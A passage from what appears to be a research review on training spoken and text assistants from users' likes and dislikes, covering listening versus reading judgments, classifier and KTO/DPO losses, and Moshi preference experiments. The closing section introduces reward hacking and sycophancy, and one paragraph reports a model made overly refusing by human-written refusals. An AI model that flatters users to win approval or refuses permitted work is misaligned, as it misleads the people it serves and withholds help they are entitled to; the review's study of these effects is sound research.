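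The effect of length also depended on how people listened. Across the four voices, the same increase in length went with between 1.8 and 6.7 more points, but the effect was close to zero when people heard the whole conversation aloud. Developers should therefore be especially wary of carrying over a preference for long answers from text.

People also rated the second reply about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they read or listened. The size of this effect didn't differ detectably between the groups, so it probably comes from receiving the replies in sequence rather than from hearing them. Developers can reduce the effect in text by showing the two replies side by side, but spoken replies have to be played one after the other. Listeners could replay the first reply after hearing the second, and they did so in 23% of cases.

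A product that asks users to choose between two spoken replies should randomise which comes first, so that the order doesn't favour one version of the assistant overall, although this can't correct any individual choice. An ordinary like or dislike avoids this problem because the user hears only one reply, though whatever they heard earlier may still affect their judgment.

### Why hearing changes the judgment

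One proposed explanation is that listeners can't set their own pace. A reader can skim a list or skip an irrelevant paragraph, but a listener has to wait for it to finish. This accounts well for the complaints about length and for the listener who thought a reply had gone wrong. It also fits the finding that longer replies gained most in the fastest voice and least in the two slowest, as expected if listeners mind the time a reply takes. But there were only four voices, and they also differed in other ways, so these results can't settle whether the explanation is right.

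Pace seems to have only a small effect on comprehension. *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found no reliable overall difference between how well people understood what they read and what they heard. Readers who could set their own pace understood slightly more than listeners, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. That difference seems unlikely to account for preferences as different as those in the fish example, where listeners understood the reply but wanted less of it.

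Memory could matter as well, because a listener has to remember the first reply while hearing the second. If this were a serious difficulty, listeners should find the task harder, agree less with one another and favour the most recent reply more strongly than readers do. Broukhim and colleagues found none of these effects. Participants in *Hear Me Out* were also about equally accurate in both forms, and those who listened reported no greater workload. However, *Hear Me Out* discusses an earlier study in which people were worse at ranking several search results when they heard the summaries. The wrestling story also suggests that memory becomes a problem when a listener has to check a long answer against a detailed request. Someone talking to an assistant in a car probably won't replay the answer, as a listener in an experiment can.

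The test with the most expressive voice suggests that an expressive voice may make differences between replies easier to notice. But with every neutral voice, listeners still had smaller gaps than readers did, so a lack of expression is at most part of the explanation.

The remaining explanation is that people treat a voice somewhat like a person. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions to a simulated assistant. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The voice made the assistant seem more human-like, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. It also made the answers seem more accurate, though the words were the same. It had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the assistant overall,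 or on whether they would check its answers elsewhere.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the results for 1,485 of these people, aged 18 to 77, in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*. The voice raised perceived human-likeness and accuracy to a similar extent in every age group.

The text stayed on the screen, so neither pace nor memory can easily explain these results. Broukhim and colleagues' listeners may have given higher ratings partly because people tend to treat a voice as a person. This tendency is a weaker explanation for why listeners and readers preferred different replies, since the same voice read both replies and should have helped both. A more convincing explanation is that listeners can't skim, at least for replies that contain too much information.

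The higher accuracy ratings also matter for dislikes. If a voice makes false statements more believable, users will dislike fewer of them, and developers will hear even less about a kind of error that already tends to go unreported.

### Using text preferences for speech

Developers can still use preferences collected from readers. On standalone requests, readers and listeners favoured the same reply in about 65% of exchanges, despite random disagreement. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only the pairs where both groups had a clear favourite. The safest text preferences to reuse are probably those where one reply won by a wide margin and the request needed no context. When only one of two replies to a factual question is right, there is little reason to want listeners to prefer the wrong one.

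Preferences about length, lists and follow-up requests are less safe to reuse, and a developer would do better to collect new ones from people who hear the replies. This costs more because listening takes longer than reading. Participants averaged 136 seconds to judge a pair by ear and 79 seconds by reading. At the study's pay of $12 an hour, nine listeners would cost about $4.10 per pair, compared with $2.40 for nine readers. Having nine listeners judge each of 20,000 pairs, the number in Cho and colleagues' dataset, would cost about $80,000 in pay alone.

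The direct comparisons also cover only part of what a spoken assistant does. In both studies, a synthesiser read aloud text that a model had written to be read, so the results apply mainly to developers who convert text data into speech. Neither study tested a speech-to-speech model's ability to suit its tone to the user or a full-duplex model's ability to change its timing. Broukhim and colleagues left out offensive material and refusals, and their participants all lived in the United States and were mostly native English speakers. People listening in a second language might care much more about speed and simple wording.

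Even likes and dislikes from a real voice product may mix judgments of heard and read replies, because some users read the transcript before they rate. A developer could separate the two by recording whether the transcript was open when the user rated the reply.

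## Turning likes and dislikes into a training objective

Training needs a loss, a number that gets larger as the model does worse on an example. Most preference training calculates its loss from pairs of replies, but each like or dislike rates a single reply, and the rated replies usually answer different requests. Developers can train a classifier to predict likes, train the assistant directly on individual likes and dislikes, or write a second reply to complete the pair. The experiments described here all used text. The formulas need only a probability for each reply, so they could also work for a speech-to-speech model that assigns probabilities to audio tokens.

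### Predicting the probability of a like

A like classifier receives the conversation, the reply and a label y, which is 1 if the user liked the reply and 0 if not. It produces a score s, which the logistic function σ converts into a probability p:

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score is the log-odds of a like, ln(p / (1 − p)). Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

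If the classifier gives a reply a 2% chance of a like, the loss is 3.91 if the user likes it and 0.02 if they don't. The trained classifier can then serve as a reward model, as one did for Meta's chatbot.

When each like comes from a separate conversation, it is harder to tell whether the reply, the request or an earlier turn led to the like. Han and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy, using a public dataset of paired replies. They kept one reply at random from each pair and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. The loss could be larger with real likes, because they depend heavily on the subject of the conversation, whereas the labels in this test came from comparing two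 replies to the same request.

A label of 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the reply, because most satisfied users leave no rating. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from users' reactions, tells its scoring model not to count silence or moving on as a clear verdict.

A classifier trained on such labels can predict likes accurately and still be a poor guide to quality. Suppose a factual answer satisfies 95% of users, 0.1% of whom press like, and a warm goodbye satisfies 80%, 1% of whom press like. The correct predicted like rates are 0.095% and 0.8%, so the goodbye scores more than eight times as high.

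One way to handle unrated replies is positive-unlabelled learning, which treats them as a mixture of good and bad. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, use it to adapt a model to one person, counting that person's past writing as liked and other people's writing as unlabelled. The method estimates the loss from the bad examples as

(loss if all unlabelled examples were bad) − g × (loss if the known good examples were bad)

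where g is the share of good examples in the mixture. The subtraction removes the penalty that good examples would otherwise receive. For unrated replies, a developer would need to know g, which likes alone can't reveal. The liked replies would also have to resemble the other good ones, and goodbyes don't resemble factual answers.

### Correcting for oversampling

Because likes are so rare, developers often oversample them, by repeating liked replies or discarding unliked ones. Han and colleagues raised the share of likes from about 0.1% to 10% of their training data. This changes the log-odds of a like:

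before: ln(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.91

after: ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20

shift: −2.20 − (−6.91) = 4.71

Oversampling multiplies the odds by the same factor, 111, for every reply. A classifier that fits the new data well therefore gives every reply a score about 4.7 too high, and a developer who wants true rates has to subtract it:

| Classifier's probability | True probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% |
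| 50% | 0.89% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) gives the general rule. If a developer keeps all the likes and keeps each unliked reply with probability k, the log-odds of a like rise by −ln k. Here k is 9/999, which again gives 4.71. If k varies, for example because the developer keeps a larger share of unliked replies from voice conversations than from text, each reply needs its own correction.

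They also prove that when likes are rare, the precision of the classifier's estimates depends on the number of likes, not the total amount of data. Developers can therefore discard most unliked replies and lose little precision, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the likes, but repeating a like 111 times adds no information.

The correction doesn't affect which of two replies scores higher, but it can affect which of two assistants has the higher average score. Suppose every reply from one assistant has a 0.5% chance of a like. For the other assistant, one reply in ten has a 6% chance and the rest have none, so the average is 0.6%. Without the correction, the classifier's average scores would be about 36% and 9%, and the less liked assistant would appear four times as popular. Developers should correct each score before averaging.

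### Training directly on single verdicts

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, trains the assistant on likes and dislikes without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. The method calculates

r = ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

value of a liked reply: v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

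value of a disliked reply: v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

loss = average of (λ − v) over all rated replies

The symbols mean:

- x is the request, with any earlier conversation, and y is now the reply.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training.
- r is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
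- z₀ is the reference point, the average r of the replies that the model would now give. It measures how far the model has drifted overall.
- σ is the logistic function, and β controls how quickly the value levels off.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for liked ("desirable") and disliked ("undesirable") replies, and λ is whichever of the two applies.

Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ is 2. A liked reply with r = 7 is about 1,100 times as likely as before. A 100-token reply reaches that ratio if each token becomes only about 7% more likely. The liked reply's value is σ(0.1 × (7 − 2)) = 0.622, so its loss is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378.

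A disliked reply with r = 5 has a value of σ(0.1 × −3) = 0.426, so its loss is 0.574. If further training reduced r to −3 while z₀ stayed the same, the loss would fall to 0.378.

The reference point z₀ discourages the model from making everything that resembles a liked reply more likely, because z₀ would then rise along with r. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it, the model's score fell by 4.0 points on a maths test and 3.6 on a set of reasoning tasks. Calculating z₀ exactly would require generating many new replies, so they estimate it from the existing data. They match each request in a small batch with the reply to a different request, average the values of r, and use zero if the average is negative.

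The class weights stop the more common verdict from dominating. With n_D liked and n_U disliked replies, the researchers recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

If users give one like for every ten dislikes, the weight on each dislike (λ_U) could be 1 and the weight on each like (λ_D) between 10 and 15. If they give three likes for every dislike, λ_D could be 1 and λ_U between 2 and 3. In both cases, the total weight on likes is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on dislikes, a range the researchers found by experiment. They suggest giving dislikes more weight when avoiding bad replies matters most, as with toxic language.

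### How well KTO works

In the original experiments, KTO worked well with very few likes. The researchers used it to train Llama-7B, an early open model, after randomly discarding up to 90% of the liked examples. The result still beat a version trained on the full paired data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies. In another test, they used KTO to train Mistral-7B on only one reply per request, which removed 72% of the data. This model won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60.0% for DPO, though each figure had a margin of error of almost four points.

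These labels came from curated preference datasets, not from users who chose whether to rate a response. The researchers labelled the winner of each pair as liked and the loser as disliked, which they call a naive assumption. They discarded likes at random, so the rest were still a fair sample of the originals. Users don't choose what to rate at random, so the result shows that KTO can handle a shortage of likes but doesn't show that it can handle selection bias.

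Later comparisons have been mixed. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on one standard dataset. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the two on school maths problems, and *Bathys* (2026) compared them on 200 difficult web-search questions:

| Comparison | Model size (parameters) | KTO | DPO |
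|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Li | 7 billion | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| *Bathys* | 9 billion | 57.0% | 49.5% |
| *Bathys* | 27 billion | 66.5% | 63.5% |

The last difference amounts to six questions. Li also tested 20 versions of DPO, counting KTO as one, and none significantly beat the original. Changing the loss typically changed scores by about one point, while changing the model's size changed them by about 50. None of these comparisons used ratings from real users either, and maths and search are very different from open-ended conversation.

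Jung and colleagues simulated more realistic feedback, in which likes and dislikes covered different requests. They argue that an assistant good at writing and bad at coding will collect likes mostly for writing and dislikes mostly for code. To imitate this, they counted replies with a helpfulness score of 5 as likes and the rest as dislikes, which produced more likes for some kinds of task than for others. KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of the three resulting datasets, though a seven-billion-parameter model did better.

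Their own method trains the assistant with binary cross-entropy, using β × r as the score. They prove that this loss is always larger than DPO's, so pushing it down also limits DPO's. The proof requires the likes and dislikes to cover the same requests, so they multiply the loss for each dislike by

P(liked | request) / P(disliked | request)

A small classifier estimates these probabilities from the request alone. If 10% of the ratings for coding requests are likes, a coding dislike gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The weighting improved results on all three datasets. However, it gives dislikes the least weight on the tasks where the assistant does worst, which a developer trying to improve the assistant on those tasks may not want.

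### Writing a better reply to make a pair

DPO needs a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l to the same request. A dislike supplies only the rejected one, so someone has to write the other. With r_w and r_l defined like r in KTO, the loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × (r_w − r_l))

Before training, r_w and r_l are both 0, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, if training raises r_w to 4 and lowers r_l to −1, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.5), or 0.474.

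The loss depends only on the difference between r_w and r_l. It would also be 0.474 if r_w were −3 and r_l were −8, although the preferred reply would then be less likely than before training. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that this drop in likelihood happens especially when the two replies are nearly identical, and its developers used a variant of DPO designed to prevent it. This matters for dislikes because a natural way to repair a disliked reply is to change a few words, which produces a nearly identical pair.

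A language model often writes the preferred reply that is paired with a disliked one in training. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a method that takes requests where the reply left the user dissatisfied and has the current model answer them again. The method treats the new replies as preferred and generates fresh ones as the model improves. This avoids paying people to write better replies, but if the speech recogniser misheard the request, the model will answer the wrong question again.

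Another approach infers what the user wanted. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 reads the messages in which users react to replies and summarises their preferences, such as a liking for concise and direct answers. It then writes the preferred reply, using that summary as an instruction. A dislike without such a message gives almost no evidence of what the user wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) revises replies both with the user's feedback and from the conversation alone, and concludes that the feedback contains information that language models can't detect without it.

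The preferred reply therefore depends on its writer's guess about what went wrong. In the Leeds example, a writer working from the transcript might assume that the woman wanted sympathy, and add "I'm sorry to hear about your sister" before the train time. Another might assume that she wanted a shorter answer and write only "11:05". The first pair would train the assistant to give longer replies and the second to give shorter ones, and neither would address the interruption. DPO would treat both pairs as equally reliable, because its loss has no term for how sure the writer was.

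A preference pair also reflects the style of whoever wrote its replies. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small language model with human-written refusals as the preferred replies to unsafe requests. The model refused more often and lost some of its earlier abilities, which the report attributes to the refusals being unlike anything the model would have written. Refusals that the model wrote itself, following an instruction, didn't have these side effects.

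Developers can reduce the guesswork by making pairs only when they have evidence of what caused the dislike, such as a fact-check or the user's own explanation. They can also ask people to compare the two replies before training, preferably by listening, since an alternative that reads better may not sound better. A written alternative can't fix a problem with timing or tone, but researchers have adapted DPO to audio streams, where the two replies in a pair can differ in either.

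### Imbalance, noise and missing ratings

| Problem | Like classifier | KTO | DPO on rewritten dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers of likes and dislikes | Oversampling helps, but shifts the probabilities | Class weights rebalance the totals | Every pair has one of each, but likes go unused |
| Wrong or misleading verdicts | Confident errors have the most influence | Extreme disagreements have little influence | Pairs ranked wrongly have the most influence |
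| Missing ratings | Unrated replies count as "not liked" | Unrated replies don't enter training | Failures without a dislike produce no pairs |

Rebalancing likes and dislikes doesn't change the mix of failures among the dislikes. The invented assistant described earlier received 80 dislikes for salient failures and 20 for unnoticed errors, although unnoticed errors were four times as common. KTO's class weights would multiply all 100 dislikes by the same number, and DPO's pairs would have the same 80/20 split. With reliable propensities, a developer could weight each example separately.

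Very active users can distort the data. *InitGen* (2026) uses KTO to train an assistant that suggests questions to its users, and adjusts the weight of feedback according to how active each group of users is. It also leaves out sets of suggestions that nobody saw. A spoken assistant needs a similar rule for interruptions, because a user who cuts off a reply never hears the end of it. Developers could remove the unheard part before training on the rating.

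Noise affects KTO differently from DPO because of the shape of KTO's loss. Suppose a liked reply has r − z₀ = −60, meaning the model has become much less likely to produce it. With β = 0.1, the reply has about 1% of its maximum influence on training, while a DPO pair with r_w − r_l = −60 has over 99% of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps reduce the effect of mislabelled examples on KTO, though it may also reduce the effect of correct ones that are hard to learn.

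This gives little protection against misleading dislikes of spoken replies. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r is zero for every reply. A dislike caused by a bad connection then has as much influence as one caused by a false statement.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO can end up favouring a minority's choice when people disagree. Suppose 60% prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, with β at 0.1. DPO's ideal solution makes the ratio of A's probability to B's about 58 times what it was, so B stays ahead only if the original model was more than about 58 times as likely to give B as A. KTO also moves the model towards A when its two weights are equal, but the proof doesn't show that A ends up more likely than B, so it is weak evidence that KTO handles disagreement better.

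## Training speech models on live conversations

Wu and colleagues built preference pairs about either timing or wording from the public's conversations with the full-duplex model Moshi. They used a language model, rather than users' likes and dislikes, to identify bad replies in the transcripts and write better ones. The study shows how a speech model can learn from live conversations, but it does not measure how well the model would learn from users' ratings.

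### From a conversation to a preference pair

The researchers let a large number of people talk to Moshi about whatever they liked, then turned the conversations into training data:

1. A speech recogniser transcribed the user's words and recorded when each one occurred. The researchers then discarded the user's audio for privacy, but kept Moshi's.
2. Mistral Large 2, a text model, scored each reply for helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting the user and failing to respond. It explained each score in writing.
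3. If a reply scored badly for its content, the same model wrote a better one, with as few changes as possible. An example in its instructions corrects "17 ounces in a pound" to 16.
4. A speech synthesiser recreated the user's side of the conversation, with every word at its original time, and spoke any new reply in Moshi's voice.
5. The researchers trained Moshi to favour the better reply, using a version of DPO.

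Language models sometimes misjudge timestamps, so the researchers also used ordinary software to detect timing faults. If Moshi had interrupted someone, the preferred reply began after the user had finished and kept the same words if they were adequate. If Moshi had stayed silent for too long, Mistral Large 2 wrote an answer for it.

In the Leeds example, this method could fix the interruption by moving the train time to after "gone into hospital". But the recreated request would be in a synthetic voice, without the strain in the woman's own.

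In the main training set of 154,301 pairs, 57% involved only a timing fault, 20% only a content fault and 23% both. In 82% of the pairs with only a timing fault, Moshi failed to answer in time, and in the other 18% it cut the user off. These figures don't measure how often Moshi made each mistake, because the researchers took only one or two bad replies from each conversation.

### What an AI judge adds and misses

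An AI judge can assess every reply, not just the few that users rate, and can notice false statements that listeners would miss. It also gives a reason for its assessment and a corrected reply.

However, the user's own opinion of each reply is missing. Wu and colleagues describe the conversations as rich in signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, but they told the judge to assess each reply in light of the turns before it, so a complaint in the next turn was not supposed to count.

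The judge also had no access to tone of voice, so it scored "tone" by whether the words of the reply seemed lively or tired. Its instructions for rewriting replies asked for a very informal style, "a bit funny and cheerful". The preferences in the data therefore partly reflect the developers' taste. That style would not suit every conversation, such as one with a user whose sister had just gone into hospital.

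Evidence from text suggests that losing the user's verdict matters. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describes an experiment in which models repaired errors inserted into written replies, with and without simulated user feedback. Where only the repair made with feedback worked, a strong AI judge correctly identified it as the better version in 80.9% of cases when a small model had made the repairs, but in only 54.6% when a larger model had.

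The judge did worse with feedback from real conversations, at 54% and 34%. Those figures are less certain because the automatic check of which repairs had worked agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 in the experiments with inserted errors).

Better detection of errors doesn't guarantee better training. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of users' feedback improved a text model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Such comparisons could understate the benefit if an AI judge misses successful repairs.

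### Training on words but not sound

Moshi produces both text and audio tokens, but Wu and colleagues applied DPO using only the probabilities of the text tokens because they found that including the audio tokens made training unstable. The model still received the audio as context.

| Training | Question answering | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| Preferences over text tokens only | 39.2 | 77.8 |
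| Preferences over text and audio, in one loss | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| Preferences over text and audio, as two losses | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| Preferences over text, with standard next-token training on audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

The question-answering figure is the average percentage correct on three sets of spoken questions. Every version trained on audio tokens scored lower than the original Moshi. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because the preferred replies had better words or timing but didn't necessarily sound better. If so, training on audio tokens taught Moshi to favour the sound of one reply over another even when it was no better.

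Training on text tokens can still change the timing of Moshi's speech. Its text stream contains padding tokens that keep the words aligned with the audio, so a delayed reply has its words and padding in different positions than an immediate one.

The researchers also divided each reply's contribution to the loss by the reply's length. Standard DPO, which lacks this adjustment, scored only 36.2 on question answering, almost the same as the original model.

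In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain how preference training can damage a voice, a problem they call acoustic drift. A preference is a single verdict on a whole reply, but training adjusts the probability of every one of the reply's many speech tokens, even though most had little to do with the verdict. The researchers found that these adjustments were weak and inconsistent compared with those for text. Over many updates, they can make the rhythm unnatural and distort the voice.

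When the researchers applied DPO to all tokens of the model VITA-Audio, its average score on knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 55.0 to 35.1, and its score for expressive speech fell from 2.55 to 1.22. Applying DPO only to text tokens prevented this harm but brought no overall gain, with scores of 54.4 and 2.56. Reinforcement learning on all tokens did much less harm than DPO on all tokens, with scores of 55.4 and 2.43.

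Chen and colleagues' own method applies reinforcement learning to the text tokens while also training the model to imitate example replies, which provide a target for every speech token. It gives the preferences more weight when the model's sampled replies differ clearly in quality and at least one is acceptable, but imitation always keeps at least 20% of the weight. The method raised the two scores to 57.6 and 2.91. In blind comparisons, people preferred the new model 68.8% of the time and the original 17.5%.

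### What Moshi learned

Wu and colleagues trained their final model on 93,490 pairs. They removed many of the examples in which Moshi had stayed silent, which reduced the share with only a timing fault to 27%. The other 73% had a content fault, and some of these also had a timing fault. Training on this mix raised question-answering scores by 3.1 points and safety scores by 6.9. In one example, a user asked for the best way to break into a house. The original Moshi offered tips, while the trained version declined.

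The researchers also trained versions on different kinds of pair:

| Training pairs | Number | Question answering | Safety | Words per 20 padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Different words, same timing | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interrupting or waiting | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Staying silent or answering | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| All kinds | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
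| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Pairs that contrasted silence with an answer improved factual accuracy more than pairs that corrected the words, possibly because Moshi sometimes failed to answer test questions and a missing answer counts as wrong. There were also more than twice as many silence-versus-answer pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their content.

The same pairs made Moshi talk much faster. The last column counts the words it produced before reaching 20 padding tokens, so a higher number means fewer gaps. Penalising long silences probably made padding less likely everywhere, including in the ordinary pauses between words. The final mix reduced this side effect, but the count was still about two and a half times its original value. The researchers deployed the model for human testing with a setting called a padding multiplier, presumably to restore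 some of the pauses.

Dislikes could cause a similar problem. If users mostly disliked an assistant for answering slowly, a developer who trained on those dislikes might produce one that rushed.

The preferences carried over only partly to another voice. Training a version of Moshi with a different female voice on the same pairs raised safety by 11.0 points but question answering by only 1.0. The model's words per 20 padding tokens rose from 19.3 to 91.3. A speech recogniser's error rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9% for the new voice, but fell slightly for the original one.

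To test longer exchanges, the researchers had people talk to the original and trained models for 30 seconds to a little over two minutes. Annotators then rated 99 conversations with each model. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model did better on coherence, engagement and relevance. At about 90 and 120 seconds, it was still more engaging, but the researchers report trade-offs with coherence and relevance. They note that the training data mostly covered the first bad reply in a conversation, so the model had learned mainly from short contexts.

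The annotators worked from transcripts, so their ratings provide little evidence of whether the faster speech bothered anyone. Automatic tests also missed some faults, such as noises during silences, and the researchers checked for these by talking to the model themselves. They suggest that future studies also collect ratings from the people in the conversations.

### Rewarding sound as well as words

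Preferences can improve a model's sound if the pairs isolate it. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, generated ten spoken versions of the same text and paired a better version with a worse one. They built separate sets of pairs for three aspects of sound:

- **Audio quality:** software predicted how listeners would rate the recording.
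- **Intelligibility:** a speech recogniser transcribed the recording, and software compared the result with the intended words.
- **Emotion:** software measured how closely the emotion matched that of the person who had spoken at the same point in a recorded phone call.

A fourth set covered meaning and contained different texts, which a language model had scored for coherence and relevance. The four sets had 165,700 pairs in total.

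| Training | Meaning (0–10) | Audio quality (1–5) | Recognition errors | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Only the reward for that column | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Meaning, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | not reported |
| All four rewards | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Combining the first three rewards improved all three qualities. Adding the emotion reward made the model's emotional match worse than it was before training, even though that reward worked well alone. Arora and colleagues suspect that the reward for meaning encourages safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression.

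These results are compatible with those from Moshi. When the words in a pair are identical, a preference can only concern the sound, so it gives useful information about the audio tokens. For pairs about meaning, Arora and colleagues trained on text alone and found that adding the speech brought no further benefit.

But no people judged the results. Arora and colleagues used the same software to predict audio quality in training and testing, so the rise from 2.16 to 3.06 shows that the model learned to get higher scores from that software. Listeners may have noticed a smaller improvement or none. Scores for meaning also rose only modestly, though the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. A duplex model, which processes speech in short blocks, barely improved its score for meaning, from 5.95 to 6.00.

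AI judges that listen to audio are not yet a good substitute for people. Chen and colleagues had people and AI judges score about eight spoken replies to each request. For the judge they used in training, the average correlation with people's rankings was 0.50 for meaning and 0.15 for sound with one speech model, and 0.58 and 0.29 with another. The replies differed less in sound than in meaning, so ranking them by sound was probably harder.

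A reward model trained specifically on speech might do better. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on two kinds of pairs. Some contrasted recordings of human conversations with synthetic speech of the same words. Others contrasted formal wording with conversational wording, both in synthetic speech made with the same settings.

Recording quality offered this model a shortcut. It could learn to give high scores to clean studio audio and low scores to noisy audio, however good the conversation was. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

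penalty = (score of preferred reply + score of rejected reply)²

If the model gives two studio recordings scores of 6 and 4, the penalty is 100. Scores of 1 and −1 keep the same gap but bring the penalty to zero. The penalty therefore pushes the model to centre each pair of scores around zero instead of giving every studio recording a high score.

With this penalty, the average score of preferred replies fell from 5.03 to 0.32, and accuracy rose from 95.4% to 96.7%. Some bias remained. Preferred replies from YouTube conversations scored around 0.8, while the median for those from scripted studio recordings was about −0.24. Using these scores as a reward could therefore encourage an assistant to sound like a YouTube recording.

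In a random sample of 20 pairs, people agreed with the dataset's labels only 76.7% of the time, so the model's high accuracy may depend on differences that listeners don't notice or care about. It was right about every YouTube pair, but background noise could have helped it recognise the human recording. It also distinguished human speech from the output of three synthesisers absent from its training data, with 91% to 98% accuracy, so it had not just memorised one synthesiser's flaws. But recognising human recordings doesn't show that the model can predict which of two synthetic replies a user would like. Lu and colleagues have not yet used it to train an assistant.

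### Rewarding good timing

Researchers have also trained speech models' timing without asking anyone to judge the responses. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use recorded conversations between people as the standard for timing. They select short windows around moments when someone starts a turn, murmurs agreement or gets interrupted. The model generates several continuations of each window, and a formula rewards it for speaking at about the time the person did and for stopping promptly when interrupted.

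Only the model's decisions within these windows affect training. Li and colleagues report better timing with little change in reasoning or factual knowledge. But in earlier work they cite, training a model's timing through all its tokens made the content of its replies worse.

Rewards for timing can also have side effects. *SteerDuplex* (2026) reports that training on a single reward can let a model produce empty speech. Training a model to yield to interruptions can make it less likely to continue after a listener's "mm-hm".

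Another limitation of recorded conversations is that the user's next words can't change in response to what the model says. *CharDuplex* (2026) addresses this by having a language model play the user during training. The simulated user can respond to each new reply, but it has no experience of its own to like or dislike.

### The search for models trained on likes and dislikes

Preference training for audio was still rare in early 2025. For *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 papers and found that only 30 (6%) applied preference learning to audio. Half of the 30 were about recognising emotion, and only three were about aligning speech models.

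The count probably missed some relevant work. The researchers left "speech" and "spoken" out of their final search terms because these returned too many irrelevant papers, and they considered only the most cited preprints. They also searched in March 2025, before most of the studies described here appeared.

Their search terms included KTO, the method designed for single likes and dislikes, but none of the 11 recent training studies they list used it. One of the 11 used people's yes-or-no judgments, with an option to skip, to train a system that generates sounds from text descriptions. These judgments are similar to likes and dislikes, but the study did not involve conversation.

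A search of preprints up to late 2026 found no speech model trained directly on users' likes and dislikes. The search did not cover companies' own reports, so a commercial assistant could be an exception.

The closest examples come from text chat. Meta's chatbot learned from the hearts that users put on its messages, as described earlier. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another chatbot whose developers trained classifiers to predict various user reactions. They kept only two, which predicted thumbs-ups and whether the user would continue the conversation. These helped select which generated replies the chatbot should learn from. The developers consider it an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

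*Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) describes a system in Baidu's voice assistant, DuerOS, that predicts user satisfaction to decide whether to answer a request or ask a clarifying question first. In a test on 1,000 live sessions, 310 of which were unsatisfactory, the new predictor caught 15 of the unsatisfactory sessions involving general questions, while an older one caught seven. The predictor can spare users some wrong answers, but it doesn't train the model that produces the speech.

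A developer could combine users' ratings with the Moshi method by having an AI judge examine the conversations that users disliked. The judge would look for the cause of each dislike and propose a better reply. The developer would also need to give it some unrated conversations and, for problems with tone, the audio.

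## What assistants learn when they are rewarded for user approval

A model rewarded for likes will produce more of whatever attracts them, whether or not it helps people. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward without improving what the developers wanted to measure. One possible result is sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best evidence comes from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have trained on real users' ratings or analysed them. All of it concerns text chat, so applying it to spoken assistants requires some extrapolation.

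### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta had a good reason to train on users' reactions. Developers usually train reward models on the judgments of expert annotators, who follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what the public wants. A heart reaction comes from someone who had the conversation and knows what they needed from it.

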